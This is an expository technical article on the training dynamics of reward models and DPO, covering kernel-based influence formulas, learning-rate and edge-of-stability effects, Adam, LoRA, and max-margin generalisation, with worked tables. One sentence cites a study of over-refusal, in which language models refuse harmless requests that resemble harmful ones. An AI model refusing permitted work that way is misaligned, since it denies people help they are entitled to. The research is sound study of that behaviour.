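The chosen response becomes less likely because "tea" and "with" lose probability to "milk". Fisch and colleagues prove that probability moves towards responses made up entirely of the word with the largest surplus in the chosen response, and that this happens faster when the two responses are similar. To show that the chosen response becomes less likely, they prove that an upper bound on its probability falls at every step. The probability itself can rise first, as it does here.

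They also consider a model with a separate weight for every response, trained on pairs that have no responses in common. The lowest possible loss then requires only that rejected responses have zero probability and chosen ones have more than zero, so nearly all the probability could go to responses that no labeler has seen. Changing $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a solution but does not rule it out. This shows that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. In this model, a first-order step on one pair always raises the chosen response's probability.

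One remedy reintroduces an explicit reward model, trained on the preference pairs, and then trains the language model so that its implicit margins match the explicit ones. Because the explicit margins are finite, the implicit margins have a finite target. Versions of this method outperformed DPO on a summarisation task when the training data was deliberately biased so that longer summaries won too often or too rarely. With unbiased data, the results were similar.

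### Later uses of the decomposition

Researchers have since applied the decomposition to other kinds of training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study over-refusal, where a language model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The paper examines how training on one prompt changes the response to another. It analyzes only the first token of the response, so the single-token formula applies without a sum over positions.

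Ren extends the framework to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method in which the effective learning rate varies from token to token. The model generates new training responses at every iteration, so the pairs of inputs that the kernel compares keep changing. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also studies reinforcement learning and cites Ren and Sutherland's analysis.

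*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that studies of individual gradient updates help explain how examples affect one another but don't show how a model's probabilities change over a whole training run. It instead tracks the most likely candidate tokens throughout training.

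## How small must the learning rate be, and do single steps add up?

The first-order formula leaves out a remainder, which one more term of the Taylor expansion makes explicit:

$$\Delta r(b) = -\eta\,\langle \nabla r(b), \nabla \ell\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, \nabla \ell^\top H_b\, \nabla \ell + O(\eta^3).$$

Here $H_b$ is the Hessian of the reward of $b$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes as each weight moves. The new term is half the squared learning rate times the reward's curvature along the loss gradient. A linear head on a frozen backbone has no such curvature, so its formula is exact.

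The smallest nonlinear case has two weights. Let a single number $x$ stand for a response, and let its reward be $r = u\,w\,x$, so that $w$ acts as a one-weight backbone and $u$ as the head. Both start at 1, and the training pair has $x = 1$ chosen over $x = 0$. The margin is 1 and the error factor is 0.269. The margin's slope with respect to each weight is 1, so the step raises both weights by $0.269\,\eta$. The reward at $x = 1$ then changes by

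$$(1 + 0.269\,\eta)^2 - 1 = 0.538\,\eta + 0.0723\,\eta^2.$$

| Learning rate | First-order change | Exact change | Share of the exact change missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0538 | 0.0545 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.610 | 12% |
| 10 | 5.38 | 12.6 | 57% |

No single learning rate is small enough for every model. The remainder is negligible when the learning rate times the curvature along the step is much smaller than the slope along the step. The curvature and slope depend on the response as well as the model. The first-order approximation is least reliable for a response whose kernel values with the chosen and rejected responses nearly cancel, because its first-order change is close to zero and the remainder can determine the sign of the change even when the learning rate is low.

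### Batches and successive steps

Suppose a training step averages the gradients of $N$ preference pairs $A_1, \dots, A_N$. To first order, the margin of an unseen pair B changes by

$$\Delta m(B) \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, K(B, A_i).$$

Within one step, the pairs' influences add up. The pairs interact only in the remainder, which contains products of one pair's gradient with another's.

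Across several steps, they also interact through the error factors. The presentation and driving-test pairs from the earlier examples have margins of −1 and −0.05 and a pair kernel of 1.84. The table shows their margins after training the linear head on both pairs with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Training | Presentation margin | Driving-test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation pair first | −0.488 | 0.116 |
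| Driving-test pair first | −0.493 | 0.114 |
| One step on the sum of both gradients | −0.482 | 0.118 |

A step on either pair raises the other pair's margin, which lowers that pair's error factor and makes the next step smaller. The single combined step uses both original error factors, so it has the largest effect. The differences are tiny here, but they grow with the square of the learning rate, and a full training run has many more steps.

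If the model is nonlinear, the kernel also changes from step to step. In the two-weight example, ten steps on the same pair with a learning rate of 0.1 raise the reward at $x = 1$ by 0.557. Adding up the ten first-order changes, each computed from the weights at that step, gives 0.551. Keeping the kernel at its starting value of 2 and updating only the error factor, from the margin predicted so far, gives 0.458. This estimate is too low because the true kernel grows to 3.1 by the end.

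The effects of single steps therefore add up if each is computed at the weights where that step is taken. Influences computed only at the start of training can miss a substantial part of the total.

Golikov and colleagues describe this drift for training in continuous time with squared error. The kernel changes at a rate given by the current prediction errors multiplied by a third-order kernel, which involves second derivatives of the output. The third-order kernel's own rate of change depends on a fourth-order kernel, and so on. Under the scaling used for infinitely wide networks, the rate of drift is proportional to one over the width.

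In a network of ordinary size, the kernel may change less than the errors do. In Ren's experiments on handwritten digits, the size of the kernel between different digits stayed relatively stable during training. Hard examples still followed a zigzag path, which Ren attributes mainly to changes in the prediction gap, the counterpart of the error factor $g$. Changes in $g$ therefore matter even when the kernel is nearly constant.

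### Momentum, weight decay and Adam

Developers rarely use the plain gradient step. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, write a general update that includes Adam with weight decay, known as AdamW:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \beta_1 v + (1 - \beta_1)\nabla \ell, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, P^{-1} v_{\text{new}} - \eta \lambda\, \theta.$$

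The vector $v$ is a running average of gradients, $P$ rescales the change in each weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Inserting this update in the first-order expansion gives

$$\Delta r(b) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla r(b),\, P^{-1} v_{\text{new}}\rangle - \eta\lambda\,\langle \nabla r(b),\, \theta\rangle.$$

Momentum, the running average of gradients, spreads a pair's influence over later steps. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, only 10% of a pair's gradient enters the update at its own step, 9% enters at the next, and about 65% has entered after ten steps. Most of the change in reward at any one step therefore comes from pairs in earlier batches.

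Weight decay has the same effect whichever pairs are in the batch. With a linear head, it changes every reward by $-\eta\lambda\, r(b)$. All rewards shrink by the same proportion, so weight decay alone cannot reverse a ranking. In the two-weight example, rewards shrink twice as fast because both weights decay.

Adam's rescaling replaces the plain inner product with a weighted one, in which weights with small recent gradients count for more. Near the start of training, the formula becomes simpler. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use an earlier result that Adam with a small learning rate initially behaves like sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount against the sign of its slope. For a single preference pair, their result becomes

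$$\Delta r(b) \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla r(b),\ \mathrm{sign}(\nabla m(A))\rangle.$$

The error factor has disappeared because it is always positive, so it changes the length of the gradient but not the signs of its entries. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 4 moves the weights exactly as far as one that it misranks with a margin of −4. In a batch, the error factors still matter because the gradients are added before the signs are taken, so pairs with larger errors have more influence on each sign.

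Sign descent can also reverse the direction of an influence. If the training pair's margin gradient is $(3,\ 1)$ and the unseen pair's is $(1,\ -2)$, their inner product is 1, so a plain gradient step raises the unseen margin. Sign descent replaces the training gradient with its signs, $(1,\ 1)$, whose inner product with $(1,\ -2)$ is −1, so it lowers the unseen margin. Predictions based on the plain pair kernel can therefore get the sign wrong for a model trained with Adam.

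Later in training, the rescaling depends on many past gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite Littwin and Yang's finding that no kernel can describe Adam in general when the batch is large. The first-order formula for one step still applies if the current values of $P$ and $v$ are known, but it no longer reduces to a fixed measure of similarity between two pairs.

### Why a small rate can change the rewards a lot

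Published learning rates for reward models look very small. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT reward model with a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, and made only one pass over the data because more passes caused overfitting. Razin and colleagues used a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and describe small rates as common for reward models.

These figures describe how far individual weights move, but a reward depends on all the weights together, so the same learning rate can change it by very different amounts under different optimisers. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and the margin's slope with respect to each is 0.001 in absolute value. A sign-descent step with a learning rate of one millionth moves every weight in the direction that raises the margin, so the margin grows by $10^9 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 1$. A plain gradient step at the same rate, with an error factor of 0.5, raises it by only 0.0005.

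In the chat experiment by Razin and colleagues, small weight changes were enough for the reward models to learn to rank nearly all of the training pairs correctly. One pass over those pairs takes about 63 steps, and a typical weight moves by well under one ten-thousandth per pass.

For a linear head trained by plain gradient descent, a safe learning rate can be calculated. The second derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the margin is $g(1-g)$, which is at most one quarter. The loss therefore has a curvature of at most $D^2/4$, where $D$ is the largest representation distance in the training data. Gradient descent is guaranteed to lower a loss if the learning rate is below 2 divided by its largest curvature, which gives

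$$\eta < \frac{8}{D^2}.$$

To prove that explicit reward models can generalise to unseen tokens, Razin and colleagues assume a learning rate below $2/B^2$, where $B$ is the length of the longest hidden representation. Two vectors of length at most $B$ are at most $2B$ apart, so their condition implies the one above. If $B$ were 379, the length of the centre of GPT-2's token averages, their limit would be about 14 millionths. This limit may be much stricter than necessary, because the component shared by all representations contributes to $B$ but cancels in $D$.

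### Training at the edge of stability

Optimisation theory has usually assumed that training stays below this kind of limit. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $a$, each gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta a$. If $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the weights overshoot the bottom by more each time, and training diverges. With a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 converges and one of 0.11 diverges.

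Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the largest curvature of the loss while training image classifiers, using all the training data at every step. The curvature tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$, then hovered at or slightly above that value. The weights began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, but training didn't diverge. The loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. When the researchers lowered the learning rate $\eta$, the curvature started rising again towards the new, higher value of $2/\eta$.

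At the edge of stability, the first-order prediction for the loss can fail completely. Suppose the gradient has length $G$ and points along the most curved direction, where the curvature is $2/\eta$. To first order, the loss falls by $\eta G^2$. The second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \cdot (2/\eta) \cdot G^2 = \eta G^2$, which cancels the predicted fall.

The prediction for rewards may still hold, because the remainder for $\Delta r(b)$ depends only on the curvature of the reward, whereas the curvature of the loss comes partly from the sigmoid. Over several steps, however, updates along the most curved direction alternate in sign and largely cancel, so a large influence at one step may have little effect a few steps later.

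Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) later looked for the same behaviour in language models in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. They take the update that the optimiser proposes and search for the smallest learning rate at which it would raise the loss, which usually takes five or six evaluations, instead of computing the Hessian. With this measure, they found that curvature keeps growing during the training of OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also derive the limit for Adam, which applies to the curvature after rescaling. Momentum with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ raises that limit 19-fold.

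Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pre-training runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its second-order approximation and simulated further training. The edge of stability was common, but it disappeared when the learning rate became small enough or the batch fell below a critical size.

They also found that the second-order approximation diverges at any learning rate, even while the real training remains stable, because the loss has slightly negative curvature in some directions. Adding the second-order term therefore improves the prediction for a small step but is unreliable over a long run.

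Both studies cover pre-training or the stage that follows it, so we don't know from them whether reward models reach the edge of stability. Small learning rates and short training runs make it less likely. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), curvature grows only if the level at which it would stabilise is above its initial level and the effective learning rate allows the increase. The Bradley–Terry loss also flattens as margins grow, because $g(1-g)$ approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar drop in curvature late in training with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.

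If a reward model does reach the edge of stability, the learning rate could affect which pairs it learns from. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks. When it reached the edge, they continued one copy at the same learning rate and another at half that rate. They compared the copies after equal amounts of training, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. With squared error, the copy that stayed at the edge learned unusual and mislabelled images faster, and typical and ambiguous ones more slowly. The groups it learned faster were those whose gradients pointed along the most curved direction and stayed large.

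With cross-entropy, the unusual images lost their advantage once the network classified them confidently, because their gradients shrank, and only the mislabelled images kept it. The Bradley–Terry error factor shrinks in the same way, so mislabelled preference pairs might gain influence at the edge too. This is speculative, since Kwag and colleagues studied image classifiers, and the effect weakened as they added classes.

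### Predicted and actual changes

Researchers could test the first-order formula directly by computing the predicted changes for a set of unseen responses, taking one step on a preference pair, and correlating the predictions with the measured changes. Repeating this at several learning rates would show where the approximation breaks down. No such measurement for reward models seems to have been published, although one could easily be in the appendix of a paper on another subject.

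The test would need precise arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language model training, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. Adding one millionth to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged, so rounding could hide the effect the test is meant to measure.

In small image classifiers, Kalra and colleagues found that the learning rate at which a step starts to raise the loss closely matched the value predicted from the loss's slope and curvature. They also measured the curvature of one dataset's loss along updates computed from another. The same method could find the learning rate at which a step on one preference pair stops lowering the loss on another, but they applied it to pre-training and fine-tuning data, not to reward models.

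Malladi and colleagues tested the linear approximation over whole fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They predicted the fine-tuned model's outputs from the total change in the weights and the gradients from before training. They counted the approximation as successful if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met this criterion and also passed tests of whether the kernel stayed stable and could solve the task by itself.

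This is encouraging because a whole run is a harder test than a single step. But recovering half of an accuracy gain is a loose standard, and meeting it is weak evidence about the error for any particular response. The approximation also uses the final weights, so it doesn't test whether influences computed at the start would have predicted the result of training.

Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel could solve a news classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave as the linear approximation predicts. They suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough for the task, while the rate that gave the best accuracy was larger and led to more complex training. Developers who choose a reward model's learning rate by validation accuracy may likewise choose one at which the first-order analysis is less accurate.

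The kernel also worked better when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, which resembles RoBERTa's pre-training. With a new classification head, the kernel's accuracy was up to 16 percentage points below that of fine-tuning, on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points with the missing-word format. An explicit reward model also adds a new head, so it may be closer to the classification-head case.

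## What changes when the backbone is trained as well?

Razin and colleagues derived their formula for a linear head on fixed hidden representations, but trained every weight in their experiments. Training the backbone adds a second term to the tangent kernel. This term changes with the head, so a formula that omits it can be exact at the first step but badly wrong a few steps later.

### The second term of the kernel

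The gradient of an explicit reward now has two parts. With respect to the head it is $h_b$, as before. With respect to the backbone's weights it is $J_b^\top u$, where $J_b$ is the Jacobian of $h_b$ (its table of slopes). The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the inner products of their parts:

$$k(b, a) = \langle h_b, h_a\rangle + \langle J_b^\top u,\ J_a^\top u\rangle.$$

Call these the head term and the backbone term. A step on pair A then gives

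$$\Delta r(b) \approx \eta\, g\,\big[\langle h_b, d_A\rangle + \langle J_b^\top u,\ (J_{a^+} - J_{a^-})^\top u\rangle\big].$$

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derive the same split for text classifiers. The head appears twice in the backbone term, so doubling the head's length quadruples that term and leaves the head term unchanged.

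The two terms can disagree about which pairs are similar. Suppose the backbone is a single matrix $W$ that turns input features $x$ into $h = Wx$. The backbone term is then $\|u\|^2 \langle x_b, x_a\rangle$, which compares the raw inputs, while the head term compares the representations. Let the two input features measure meaning and wording, and let $W$ double the first and halve the second. The training pair's responses differ by $(1,\ 1)$ in the inputs and an unseen pair's by $(1,\ -2)$. Their representations differ by $(2,\ 0.5)$ and $(2,\ -1)$, so the pair kernel is

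$$K = 3.5 - \|u\|^2.$$

A step on the training pair raises the unseen pair's margin when the head has length 1 but lowers it when the head has length 3, where the kernel is −5.5. Real backbones are far from linear, so the example shows only that the backbone term can reverse the sign of an influence.

The backbone term also lets a reward model fit patterns that the head alone cannot. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if the matrix of kernel values on the training set is positive definite, some small change in the weights can correct any combination of training errors. The head term alone cannot meet this condition on a large dataset. For example, Llama-3.2-1B has representations with 2,048 entries, so the head term's kernel matrix has a rank of at most 2,048, and a head trained on 77,000 pairs cannot move all their margins independently. For a RoBERTa-base classifier on CB,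 a small text classification dataset, Tomihari and Sato measured a rank of 18 for the head term and 608 for the backbone term. The extra freedom helps the model fit subtle pairs, but presumably also helps it fit mislabelled ones.

### A head that starts at zero

If the head starts at zero, so does the backbone term. The gradient of the loss with respect to every backbone weight is then zero, so the first gradient step changes only the head, and the frozen-backbone formula is exact for that step at any learning rate. The head is no longer zero after that step, so the backbone starts to change at the second.

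The divergence is easy to follow in the two-weight reward model $r = u\,w\,x$ from the discussion of learning rates. This time the head $u$ starts at 0 and the backbone weight $w$ at 1. The training pair again has $x = 1$ chosen over $x = 0$, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Steps taken | Margin, both weights trained | Margin, backbone frozen | Backbone term's share of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
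| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 17% |
| 5 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 36% |
| 10 | 2.64 | 1.55 | 42% |

Adam makes the backbone move sooner. With its usual settings, it moves each backbone weight by about three quarters of the learning rate on the second step, however small the gradient, unless the gradient is close to the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because Adam's step size depends so little on the gradient's size, the backbone's contribution early in training grows in proportion to the length of the head's weight vector rather than its square.

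Some reward models start differently. Hong and colleagues trained heads with an initial length of 1, so the backbone term was present from the first step. An implicit reward model gives every response a reward of zero at the start, but its backbone still moves immediately because its pretrained unembedding matrix is far from zero.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the backbone term. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product $BA$ is added to it. At rank 8, this reduces the number of trainable weights for a 768-by-768 matrix from 589,824 to 12,288.

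Developers usually start $B$ at zero and fill $A$ with random numbers. The slopes with respect to $A$ are then zero, so the first step changes only $B$. Let $G_b$ be the gradient of the reward of $b$ with respect to the full matrix. The gradient with respect to $B$ is $G_b A^\top$, and the matrix's contribution to the kernel changes from $\langle G_b, G_a\rangle$ to

$$\langle G_b A^\top,\ G_a A^\top\rangle.$$

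With the adapter, only the part of each gradient that lies in the 8 directions spanned by the rows of $A$ contributes to the backbone term. Averaged over random choices of $A$, this multiplies the term by $\sigma^2 r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries of $A$. On average, the adapter therefore shrinks the backbone term without changing which responses count as similar.

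Tomihari and Sato prove that a single random $A$ comes close to this average with high probability if the backbone is linear. They bound the probability from below by $1 - 4e^{-(\epsilon^2 - \epsilon^3) r/4}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. Since $\epsilon^2 - \epsilon^3$ is at most 4/27, the bound is negative at every rank below 38, including rank 8, so it guarantees nothing for small adapters.

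On CB, the backbone term measured 13.9 with full fine-tuning and 0.0226 with LoRA, compared with 51.0 for the head term. The backbone term's spectrum had a similar shape in both cases. Under plain gradient descent, a model with a new head and LoRA adapters would at first behave almost as if its backbone were frozen. Adam would undo much of LoRA's reduction of the backbone term because it rescales small gradients.

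### Lazy training and feature learning

A long head makes the backbone term large, but it also makes the whole kernel steadier. A slight movement of the representations then changes the reward a lot, so the reward can reach its target before the kernel has changed much. The next table uses the two-weight model again, with $w$ starting at 1. It gives the kernel of the response $x = 1$ with itself before and after small steps raise that response's reward by 1.

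| Head at start | Backbone term's share at start | Kernel at start | Kernel after the reward rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 90% | 10 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 99% | 101 | 101.4 |

Leaving out the backbone term therefore works best when the head is short and training has just begun, while keeping the full kernel and treating it as constant works best when the head is long. A reward model with a head of moderate length may fit neither approximation.

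Training in which the kernel barely changes is called lazy. Jacot and colleagues obtained it by making layers infinitely wide. Golikov and colleagues illustrate the argument with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons whose output is divided by $\sqrt n$. Each weight then moves by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, but together these movements change the output by an amount that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. The kernel is an average over neurons. Each neuron contributes two terms, and the second contains the square of its output weight, just as the backbone term contains the head twice.

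The division by $\sqrt n$ matters because, in the set-up that developers normally use, the kernel keeps changing even in wide networks. The output weights start at about $1/\sqrt n$ and receive changes that do not shrink with width. The size of a modern language model is therefore not enough reason to expect lazy training. Lazy training also does not require great width. Chizat and co-authors (2019) showed that scaling up a network's output produces it too, and lengthening the head is one way to do that.

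The alternative is feature learning, in which the representations move substantially and the kernel moves with them. A step on pair A changes the representation of $b$ by approximately

$$\Delta h_b \approx \eta\, g\, J_b\,(J_{a^+} - J_{a^-})^\top u.$$

Training the backbone may bring the features of two replies close together even if they started far apart. A training pair that had no influence on an unseen pair in the first epoch can then strongly influence it in the third, and the kernel measured at the start does not predict this change.

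Theorists disagree about how much a fixed kernel can explain. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can evolve even in the lazy regime if they are defined by statistical correlations between data points instead of by individual activations. For predicting the effect of a training pair, whether the kernel changes matters more than how features are defined.

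Tomihari and Sato tested the role of the head's length by training the head alone before training the whole classifier. On CB, this lengthened the head from 0.951 to 24.8, which should multiply the backbone term by about 680 if the square law holds. The term's measured size rose from 13.9 to 7,250, a factor of about 520, which is good agreement given that the head's direction also changed.

They also report that the backbone's share of the total predicted change rose from 20% to 100%. This is weaker evidence about length, because it would happen with a short head too. Once the head has converged on the training data, its average gradient is close to zero, so the head term's contributions cancel. The LoRA runs support this explanation. After head training, the backbone term's size was only 1.51, compared with 51.0 for the head term, but the backbone's share was still about 100%.

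Longer heads kept the representations closer to their pretrained state. In LoRA runs on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the representations moved 10.6 units with a new head and 4.63 with a head trained first. Training the head first also reduces the initial errors, which could explain part of the difference. But when Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head directly, the representations moved less with longer heads in almost every case.

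### Does the kernel stay fixed during fine-tuning?

Malladi and colleagues call fine-tuning kernel-like only if each step's change in the output is close to its first-order prediction and the output's gradient stays close to its value before training. The second condition is much stricter, and the one-step formula needs only the first.

Their theory explains why filling in a missing word might satisfy both. If the task resembles pretraining, a sufficiently wide pretrained model already solves it, so the slope of the loss with respect to the output is nearly zero and training changes little. They note that a randomly initialised head cannot meet this condition, because its initial errors do not shrink to zero as the model gets wider.

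By that reasoning, the theory does not cover explicit reward models with new heads. It also does not cover implicit reward models, whose margins all start at zero and whose error factors therefore all start at one half. A model that answers "Yes" or "No" to a question about the response comes closest to meeting the theory's condition. The kernel may still stay fixed in the other two cases, but this argument gives no reason to expect that.

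Ren and Sutherland's analysis makes the weaker assumption that the relative influence of examples on one another stays roughly stable. Ren supports this with the handwritten-digit experiments. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same stability in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Computing the full kernel would have taken too much compute, so they used the one-step formula to bound its size. They divided the squared change in an old example's log-probability by the squared sizes of the formula's other two factors, which gives an approximate lower bound on the kernel's squared size. The bound settled after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

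The kernel can change even while its lower bound stays steady. Even if its size were steady, its sign could change, and the sign decides whether a training pair helps or harms an unseen one. The few dozen steps before the bound settles may also matter. In the chat experiment by Razin and colleagues, one pass over the data took about 63 steps, so a kernel that took as many steps to settle as the bound did would be changing for much of the first pass. This comparison is rough because their learning rate was a tenth of the one that Zhang and colleagues used.

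In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) try to make training lazy by adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$. They then compare the fine-tuned model with a linearised one, which uses only the gradients at $\theta_0$. The table gives their results for RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2, a sentiment classification task.

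| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap between fine-tuned and linearised outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' conclusion that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer holds only when the penalty is strong. Weak penalties left the gap wider than no penalty did. Even at $\lambda = 50$, where the weights moved less than an eighth as far as without a penalty, the gap shrank by only 39%. Staying close to the pretrained weights seems to help less than the theory suggests. Their theoretical bound on the gap also grows with training time and covers only squared error and plain gradient descent.

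They also used the initial kernel to predict how well fine-tuning would go. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after a small constant is added to each, tracked accuracy fairly well across tasks but could be uninformative within a task. On IMDb film reviews, different choices of layers gave condition numbers from about 10 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

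### Frozen and trained backbones in practice

Razin and colleagues justify analysing fixed representations partly by noting that reward models with frozen backbones have performed competitively, citing ArmoRM (Wang et al., 2024). A competitive score shows that fixed representations can hold enough information for good rankings, but not how much better the same model would have been with a trained backbone. Measuring that would require training two reward models from the same backbone on the same preference pairs, updating only the head in one and the backbone as well in the other.

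Tomihari and Sato provide an indirect comparison using classifiers. They fitted the CB training labels with a fixed kernel, which imitates training in the lazy regime. The kernel's head term alone gave 79.2% accuracy on test examples. Adding the backbone term from a model with a new head raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, to 79.8%. When the head was trained first, the full kernel reached 86.3%. If reward models behave similarly, training the backbone may help more once the head already points in a useful direction, but this evidence comes from one small dataset with labels instead of preferences.

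Developers can also choose a compromise between freezing the backbone and training it freely. Yang and co-authors (2024) train a reward model's backbone while regularising its hidden states. The weight penalty in the SST-2 experiment is another compromise, and moderate values did not reduce accuracy in that experiment.

### Do the extra terms overturn the frozen-backbone analysis?

Razin and colleagues note that training the backbone adds terms to their formula, but they leave these out because the terms depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret. They justify the omission with experiments in which they trained all the weights. Explicit reward models still performed better than implicit ones on reworded responses, as the frozen-backbone analysis predicts. They conclude that the extra terms do not counteract the mechanism they identified.

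A second check tests the assumption more directly. With fixed representations, long training turns the head towards the max-margin separator, the shortest head that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. An unseen pair should therefore end up ranked correctly if its difference vector has a positive inner product with that separator. For the paraphrased agree-or-disagree responses, this inner product was positive for every pair with instruction-tuned models and for about 97% of pairs with base models. The fully trained explicit reward models ranked all these pairs correctly, so the frozen-backbone prediction was almost always right.

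However, the task was easy and nearly every prediction was "correct", so the check was unlikely to reveal pairs on which the backbone term changes the outcome. The results are also consistent with either a small backbone term or a large one that favours the same response. One could settle this by measuring the two terms separately, which means taking one step with the backbone frozen, taking the same step from the same weights with the backbone trainable, and comparing the changes in reward.

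For implicit reward models, the extra terms have reversed a prediction in at least one case. Razin, Malladi and colleagues saw likelihood displacement with single-token responses, even though the frozen-backbone formula rules it out there. The ranking of the trained pair still improved, which suggests that the formula predicts which response gains on the other more reliably than it predicts whether either reward rises or falls.

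## When does the analysis predict which unseen pairs are ranked correctly?

The first-order formula describes a single training step, but whether a reward model ranks an unseen pair correctly depends on many steps. The frozen-backbone analysis still gives three testable predictions. The sign of the pair kernel predicts whether one step on a training pair raises or lowers an unseen pair's margin. The geometry of the whole training set predicts which unseen pairs the model ranks correctly after long training. The difference between the explicit and implicit formulas predicts which of the two types of reward model generalises better to a given kind of test data.

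One of these predictions can hold when another fails. For example, a reward model can follow the formula exactly at every step and still misrank a pair that most of the steps moved toward the correct ranking. Most of the published evidence concerns the least specific of the three predictions, the comparison between the two types of reward model.

### The ranking after long training

In their Theorem 2, Razin and colleagues analyze training that continues indefinitely. They assume a frozen backbone, plain gradient descent on the average loss, and training responses that are each a single token. They also assume that some linear head and some unembedding matrix would each rank every training pair correctly, and that the learning rate is below the limit discussed earlier, $2/B^2$, where $B$ is the length of the longest hidden representation (if $\beta$ exceeds 1, the limit is divided by $\beta^2$).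 Under these conditions, the training loss of both the explicit and the implicit reward model falls to zero, but their predictions on unseen responses are very different.

The result for the explicit model comes from an older theorem about logistic regression, which applies because the Bradley–Terry loss with a frozen backbone is a logistic regression loss on the pairs' difference vectors. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry et al., 2017) covers the case where some weight vector ranks every training pair correctly. Larger weights can then always reduce the loss further, so the weights grow without bound under gradient descent, while their direction converges to that of the max-margin separator $u^*$. This is the head with the smallest norm that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1.

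From some step onwards, the explicit model therefore correctly ranks every unseen pair whose difference vector has a positive inner product with $u^*$. This part of the theorem holds for responses of any length, because the head uses only the representation of the whole response.

An example shows how this prediction differs from one based on single steps. Suppose the first entry of a representation measures length and the second measures kindness. In nine training pairs, labelers chose the longer reply, each with difference vector $(2,\ 0)$. In a tenth pair, they chose a kinder but shorter reply, with difference vector $(-1,\ 1)$. In an unseen pair, the chosen reply is longer but less kind, with difference vector $(2,\ -1)$.

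The unseen pair has a pair kernel of 4 with each of the nine pairs and −3 with the tenth. Nine of the ten training pairs push its margin up, so the first few steps suggest that the model will rank it correctly. But the max-margin separator is $(0.5,\ 1.5)$, which gives the unseen pair a margin of −0.5. The table shows training from a head of zero, with a learning rate of 1 and all ten pairs in every step.

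| Steps | Margin of each of the nine pairs | Margin of the tenth pair | Margin of the unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | −0.8 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −0.1 |

The model ranks all ten training pairs correctly before step 30, and it ranks the unseen pair correctly until roughly step 250. The unseen pair's ranking then reverses because of the error factors. By step 300, the tenth pair's error factor is about 14 times that of each of the other nine, which is enough to outweigh all nine together.

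The max-margin separator depends only on the pairs that are hardest to fit. Replacing the nine pairs with nine thousand copies would delay the reversal but not prevent it. If the tenth label were wrong, that one label would eventually determine how the model ranks the unseen pair.

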